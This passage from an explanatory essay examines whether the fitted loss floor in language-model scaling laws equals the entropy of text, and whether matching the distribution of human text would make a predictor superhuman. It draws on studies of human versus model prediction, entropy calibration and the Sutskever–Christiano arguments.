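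A model with unlimited computation could find each key and bring its loss down to the entropy, so this text can in principle satisfy Henighan and colleagues' condition. But the loss would stay at 1 bit until a model could search a substantial share of the 2¹²⁸ keys, and the drop couldn't be predicted from the losses of smaller models. Taking N to infinity in a scaling law only extends the trend of the fitted models and doesn't describe what a predictor with unlimited computation would do.

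Agreement between different kinds of model doesn't show that the fitted floor is the entropy of text either. Cagnetta and colleagues compared several types of transformer with Mamba, another network design, and infini-gram, which looks up matching passages in its training text. With enough data, all of them approached the same curve of loss against context length. From this, the team concluded that the curve is a property of the dataset, not of any particular model. This is good evidence that no single architecture's quirks explain the curve. But all these predictors are fast, so they would agree just as well on a loss of 1 bit per bit for the pseudorandom bits.

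Ordinary text contains little that resembles AES output. In a milder and more realistic case, the computation is feasible but no model in the fit has learned it. Suppose that one character in 200 is a digit that a predictor could calculate. Guessing these digits instead adds 0.017 bits per byte to the loss, and if every model in the fit guesses them, all of that goes into E. A researcher would hardly notice an error of this size, because the standard error of the corrected Chinchilla floor is about 0.011 bits per byte, assuming four bytes per token. A larger model that learned to calculate the digits could then achieve a loss below the supposed entropy of text.

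E therefore includes the free choice and accident that the irreducible entropy objection relies on. It also includes any inference, such as the kind Yudkowsky's argument relies on, that is too difficult for both the models in the fit and the larger models whose losses the formula extrapolates. The thought experiment doesn't estimate how much of E for real text is inference, and a floor of 0.6 bits per byte is compatible with almost none or a substantial share.

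### What E can support

The safest upper bound on the conditional entropy is the lowest loss measured on text new to the model. E is normally lower, so it would be a tighter bound, but only if models could get arbitrarily close to it. A fit that underestimates E could put it below the entropy. For example, if the corrected Chinchilla floor of 1.817 nats per token were exactly the entropy, no model could achieve the original estimate of 1.693.

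How much E can tell us depends on what we are willing to assume:

| Use of E | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Helping to forecast the loss of somewhat larger models of the same kind | The formula holds a little beyond the measured range |
| An upper bound on the conditional entropy | Models with the same context window could get arbitrarily close to E on new text |
| The conditional entropy itself | Those models could also learn and carry out every computation that would improve their predictions |

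The forecast has the best evidence of these uses, because researchers can check it by training a larger model. Nobody has a test of the condition in the last row that covers ordinary text, and the pseudorandom bits show that this condition can fail completely while the fit looks excellent.

An upper bound can also provide stronger evidence against the objection than for it. If models could get close to zero loss on new text, very little of that text could be noise, and the objection would be much weaker. The zero floor for code would be such a result if there were any way to confirm it. A high floor is much weaker evidence for the objection, because pseudorandom text has a high floor and almost no noise.

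To show that a stretch of text is noise, an objector needs a lower bound on its entropy. No number of model losses can provide this bound; it has to come from knowledge of how the text was made. We know coin flips are noise because we know how coins behave, and researchers could calculate the entropy of their lists of primes because they had generated the lists themselves. Nobody knows the process behind a novel or a news report in that much detail, and asking many readers to continue the same passage gives only indirect evidence about that process.

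## Whether matching the distribution of human text makes a system superhuman

If a predictor had no excess loss, calling it superhuman could mean that it predicts text with a lower log loss than people do, that it writes better text, or that it carries out computations they can't. A system can have any one of these abilities without the others. For example, a factoring program on a laptop finds factors that no person could find by hand, but it can't write a sentence.

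### Lower log loss than people

Ward A's belief that GPT-2 already predicted most text better than people has good experimental support. *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022; published in a journal in 2024) compared people and models on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. In one game, 60 people read random passages a token at a time, typing the token they thought most likely to come next before seeing the right answer. Their average accuracy over 18,530 guesses was 29%, while GPT-3's accuracy on the same dataset was 56%. Even GPT-Neo-125M, which has less than a thousandth as many parameters as GPT-3, did better than every player.

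Accuracy counts only the top guess, so the researchers also estimated people's log loss. Nobody can write down probabilities for the 50,000 or so tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary, but people can compare two tokens at a time. Write h(x) for the probability a person gives to token x, and y for the token that really came next. Then

h(y) = 1 / Σ [h(x) / h(y)],

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, including y. If only three tokens were possible, and somebody thought the other two were half and a quarter as likely as y, h(y) would be 1/(1 + 0.5 + 0.25), or 57%.

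To avoid asking 50,000 questions about each passage, the researchers drew the competing tokens from GPT-2 small, a model with 117 million parameters, and weighted the answers to correct for that choice. Fifty-four people made 1,640 comparisons in total. The participants' estimated loss was higher than GPT-2 small's, and the researchers describe the differences between people and models as much larger than half a bit per token.

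The test probably underestimates people's ability. Players had to choose from 11 probabilities between 1% and 99%, and some found the scoring hard to understand. Anyone who is bad at stating probabilities gets a high loss, however well they read. Tokens are also unfamiliar units. When Shlegeris and colleagues counted only tokens that were whole words, the gap in accuracy shrank considerably, though they couldn't tell whether the odd tokens had caused it. Lack of practice explains less, since seven players made more than 500 guesses each, which took roughly five hours, and still scored between 26% and 32%.

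Shlegeris and colleagues rejected an earlier, often-repeated comparison that favoured people, because of how it arrived at the human figure. It gave people a perplexity of about 12, against 20.5 for GPT-3, or about 3.6 and 4.4 bits per word. (Perplexity is 2 to the power of the loss in bits.) Nobody had measured people's predictions to get the 12. It came from asking people how human various sentences looked, then extrapolating a curve far beyond the weak models used to fit it.

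Other measurements suggest that the size of the gap depends on the material. *Humans and language models diverge when predicting repeating text* (2023) reports that GPT-2, after extra training on story transcripts, was about as accurate as people on the first presentation of a passage and far more accurate only when the passage was repeated. In *Human predictions of spoken language are more accurate...* (2024), Botch and Finn had 300 people predict words in a story, some from a recording and others from written text. The listeners were more accurate than both the readers and the language models. They may have benefited from tone and timing, which a transcript leaves out, so they and the models may not have had equal information. The comparison also measures accuracy, not log loss.

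Oh and Linzen (2025), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, use reading times as evidence. People read predictable words faster, so their reading times show roughly what they expected without requiring them to state a guess. For years, the models that predicted text best also explained reading times best. Studies from about 2022 onwards found the reverse, and Oh and Linzen argue that upcoming words are more predictable to the newer models than to readers.

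They attribute most of this to memory. By their figures, an English-speaking child has encountered at most 100 million words by the age of 12, while some models have trained on trillions. A model can therefore complete "Elvis Presley was born in the city of" with "Tupelo", a word that is close to noise for a reader who never learned the fact. It can also recall exact words from many pages back. So part of the models' lead comes from having more information and may have little to do with working out anything difficult.

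People who predict text less accurately than GPT-2 still write far more coherently than it does. A low log loss is therefore poor evidence of general ability, at least at the levels GPT-2 reached.

### Text that a judge can't tell from a person's

Matching the distribution exactly would have a direct consequence for what a system writes. Yuxi Liu's essay *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* imagines a judge who reads a stream of text and has to decide whether a person or a machine produced it. The judge knows the probability that each of them would give to every token, and keeps multiplying the ratios together. When a person is writing, the logarithm of the running total grows on average by

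L − H

per token, where L is the machine's log loss and H is the entropy of the person's text. This is the machine's excess loss. If the judge stops at odds of 10 to 1, the expected number of tokens is about

T = ln 10 / (L − H),

with losses in nats. Halving the excess loss doubles the time the machine can survive.

The original Chinchilla fit put that model's loss 0.23 nats per token above the floor, so the judge would need about 10 tokens to reach a verdict. The corrected fit lowers the excess to 0.16 nats per token, so the judge would need about 15. Both calculations assume that the fitted floor equals the entropy of text.

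Human judges are much slower than the ideal judge. In *Human or Not?*, an online game from early 2023, people chatted for two minutes with a stranger or a bot and then guessed which it was. They guessed right 60% to 70% of the time. Liu estimates from this that people gather evidence 5 to 14 times more slowly. The estimate is crude because the game used several models and the calculation assumes that GPT-4 follows the Chinchilla law.

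With zero excess loss, every likelihood ratio is 1, so the odds never change and even a judge with unlimited time could do no better than chance. The predictor's typical output would then be as good as typical human writing, with the same share of dull blog posts, misspellings and arithmetic errors. This favours the irreducible entropy objection. The predictor may still be far more capable than the people it imitates, like Yudkowsky's actress who is cleverer than the man she plays, but its output would reproduce their mistakes.

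A small excess loss doesn't guarantee convincing text, however. Imagine a model that always gives 1% of its probability to tokens no writer would use at that point, and divides the other 99% exactly as it should. On human text this costs

−log₂ 0.99 = 0.0145 bits per token,

which is tiny. But a 500-token sample from the model contains about five absurd tokens. Reading human text, the ideal judge would need about 230 tokens to reach odds of 10 to 1 that a person wrote it. Reading the model's text, the same judge would be certain at the first absurd token, which comes after about 100 tokens on average. The formula for T treats these two cases as roughly equal, and Liu notes that this holds only when the machine is already close to human.

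The example helps to explain how GPT-2 could beat people at prediction and still write worse than they do. Shlegeris and colleagues point out that a predictor has to assign probabilities to every plausible continuation, while a writer has to find only one. Someone who gives the actual next word a tenth of its true probability loses 3.3 extra bits on it, but may still write a good sentence with a different word.

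A predictor that can't do a computation may also write something that people could easily write better. If a feasible model makes up a hash and then prints a phrase to go with it, a judge with a laptop can hash the phrase and see that the two don't match. Any person with the same laptop can produce a pair that does match.

### Whether trained models match the distribution

Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, checked how close real models come to matching the distribution of human text. They compared a model's average log loss on human text with its average log loss on its own output, which is the entropy of that output. If a model matched the true distribution, both numbers would equal the entropy of human text. A model is "entropy calibrated" if the two numbers agree.

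If a predictor's average loss on human text differs from its average loss on text it generates, its distribution doesn't match that of human text, but equal losses don't prove a match. For example, a predictor that puts 50% on heads loses 1 bit per flip both on a coin that lands heads 70% of the time and on flips it generates itself. It is calibrated in this sense, even though its loss on the real coin is higher than it needs to be.

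The researchers tested 19 base models, which had no instruction tuning and ranged from 410 million to 72 billion parameters. Each model received a short opening from a Wikipedia article, a story or the solution to a programming problem, and continued it for up to 1,024 tokens. The models' losses on human text stayed level or fell slightly over the course of a passage, while their losses on their own text were higher and kept rising.

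Accumulating errors are the likely cause. In training, a model predicts each token from text that people wrote, but when it generates, it predicts from its own output. One odd token makes the context slightly unlike anything in the training data, which makes the next token more likely to be odd too.

Larger models hardly improved on prose. Cao and colleagues found that the gap between the two losses shrinks roughly as model size to the power −0.05 for prose and −0.3 for code. At those rates, reducing the gap to a tenth would take a model about 2,000 times larger for code and 10²⁰ times larger for prose. Newer model families did better on prose, with exponents of about −0.13, but they would still need to be about 50 million times larger.

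They offer a simplified theory of the difference. Suppose a model goes wrong whenever it produces a token that it met only once in training. The chance of producing one falls as

m^(1/α − 1),

where m is the number of training tokens and α measures how steeply frequencies drop from common tokens to rare ones. For prose, α is close to 1, so the exponent is close to zero and more data always brings in nearly as many new rarities. For code, α is about 1.5, which gives −1/3. The agreement with the measured exponents is encouraging, but it rests on only three datasets.

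*On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (Jacobs and Grobol, 2026) found a different mismatch, between models' predictions and people's guesses. At least 100 people had supplied the next word for each of 3,085 sentence openings, such as "He hated bees and feared encountering a". The best of the Pythia models tested, with 2.8 billion parameters, gave a probability of only about 25% to words that 75% of people had chosen. Larger models came closer to ranking the answers as people did. This is weaker evidence about text than Cao and colleagues' test, because people filling a blank may choose the obvious word more often than authors do.

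Even large base models drift away from human text, but chatbots can write long, coherent answers partly because developers suppress unlikely tokens and partly because of instruction tuning, which is further training to follow requests. Cao and colleagues found that instruction tuning and sampling at a lower temperature, which favours more likely tokens, both reduce the entropy of a model's output and raise its loss on human text. The largest instruction-tuned models now have too little entropy instead of too much. The researchers also prove that the entropy can be corrected without raising the loss, but the procedure is too slow to use. A chatbot's answers are therefore not samples from the distribution of human text, so Liu's argument does not limit them to the quality of typical human writing.

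### Prompts that people can't answer

Even a predictor whose samples looked perfectly human could do things that no human can. Excess loss is an average over the contexts that occur in human text, but a user can choose contexts that almost never occur there. For example, she could enter a list of factored numbers that ends with a 600-digit product whose factors nobody knows. Such lists nearly always continue with the correct factors, so a loss-optimal predictor would have to supply them.

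No single document from this predictor would surprise a judge, because people publish lists of factored numbers too. The predictor is superhuman because it can find the factors from the product alone, whereas people make these lists by multiplying factors they already have. A user can prompt it with products as often as she likes, even if such lists are rare in ordinary text. She can do the same with other kinds of text that state outcomes before their causes.

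Her wording would matter, though. If she wrote that mathematicians had tried for years to factor the number and failed, the most likely continuation would be more text about their failure. The predictor might need to compute the factors to rule out some continuations, but it would be unlikely to print them. To get the predictor's best answer, a user has to set up a document in which a person would have given that answer.

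Open continuations can also yield more than typical human output if the user reads the probabilities instead of sampling from them. Suppose that people get a certain kind of sum right 70% of the time and scatter their mistakes over many wrong answers. Samples from a loss-optimal predictor will also be wrong 30% of the time, but the most probable answer will always be right, so a user who picks it every time will get a perfect score. This fails if most people make the same mistake, because the most probable answer is then wrong.

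Similarly, in the hospital report, a doctor might learn a lot from the loss-optimal probabilities for "elevated" and "normal", even though the next word remains uncertain. The objection is right that the predictor needn't identify the outcome, but assigning the best possible probabilities can be a superhuman ability.

All of this describes a loss-optimal predictor. A trained model given the 600-digit product, however, could do no better than a spread of guesses, like a player in Christiano's encrypted game.

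### Asking for a wiser person

Sutskever suggested asking a network what a very wise person would do, which goes beyond questions that human text already answers. Patel asked where the network would get that person's insight, and Sutskever answered that it would come from data about ordinary people. He argued that predicting them well requires understanding what produces their behaviour, including their thoughts, feelings and ideas. A network that understood this could work out how a person with a given set of characteristics would act, even if nobody had ever had that combination.

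But a lower log loss needn't lead a model to do this. Ordinary people wrote nearly all the texts that describe what a very wise person would do. Given the opening of such a text, a loss-optimal predictor would therefore continue with an ordinary writer's idea of wisdom, which may be quite different from actual wisdom.

Suppose a chess model trains on games labelled with the players' ratings, none of them above 2,800, and a user then labels a new game with a rating of 3,500. The model may have learned how play changes as ratings rise, and extend that trend to moves that no player in the records would have found. Or it may treat 3,500 as a misprint, or as a beginner's false claim. Models that respond in any of these three ways could have exactly the same loss on the existing games, because none of those games has a rating above 2,800.

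Sutskever might still be right about how networks behave, since they often generalise beyond their training examples. But that is a claim about how particular networks learn, and it doesn't follow from what a network must do to reach the best possible loss. Researchers would have to test it by giving networks such prompts.

### Thinking in order to predict people, or by predicting them

Paul Christiano raised a related question in a comment on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*. He asked whether a model does its most useful thinking in order to predict people's words or by predicting them. In the first case, the model works something out by its own methods and uses the result to predict the text. In the second, it reaches correct conclusions by reproducing the steps it has learned that people write down when they reason.

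Christiano proposed comparing a model's direct prediction of a news story's outcome with its prediction of what a person would write while thinking step by step about that outcome. If the step-by-step version does better, some of the model's ability comes from copying human reasoning. He thought each version was already better in some ways. Direct prediction benefits from a great deal of unspoken knowledge about news stories that people lack, but he expected copying human steps to be the most useful way to apply models to most economically valuable work.

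The answer affects how far prediction could take a model beyond the people who wrote its training text. A model that copies human steps can still outdo any one person by working faster and combining knowledge from many fields, but it depends on people having written down the right kind of steps. A model that reasons in order to predict does not depend on this, and Yudkowsky's examples of primes and hashes all require reasoning of this kind. Christiano agreed that it would prevail as excess loss approached zero, where copying human steps would help a model only by giving it a tiny amount of extra computation. But he expected AI to transform the world well before models came near that limit, which leaves the question to experiment.

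The achievements of the strongest systems of 2026 can't alone show whether matching the distribution of human text makes a system superhuman, because developers also train these systems with reinforcement learning. That training rewards a correct answer or a completed task, whether or not any person would have written the same steps. If such a system solves a problem that no mathematician had solved, the ability might come from predicting text, from the rewards, or from rewards that strengthened something the system had already learned through prediction. To tell which, researchers would have to give the problem to the base model, before any reinforcement learning, and make sure that no solution had appeared in its training text.
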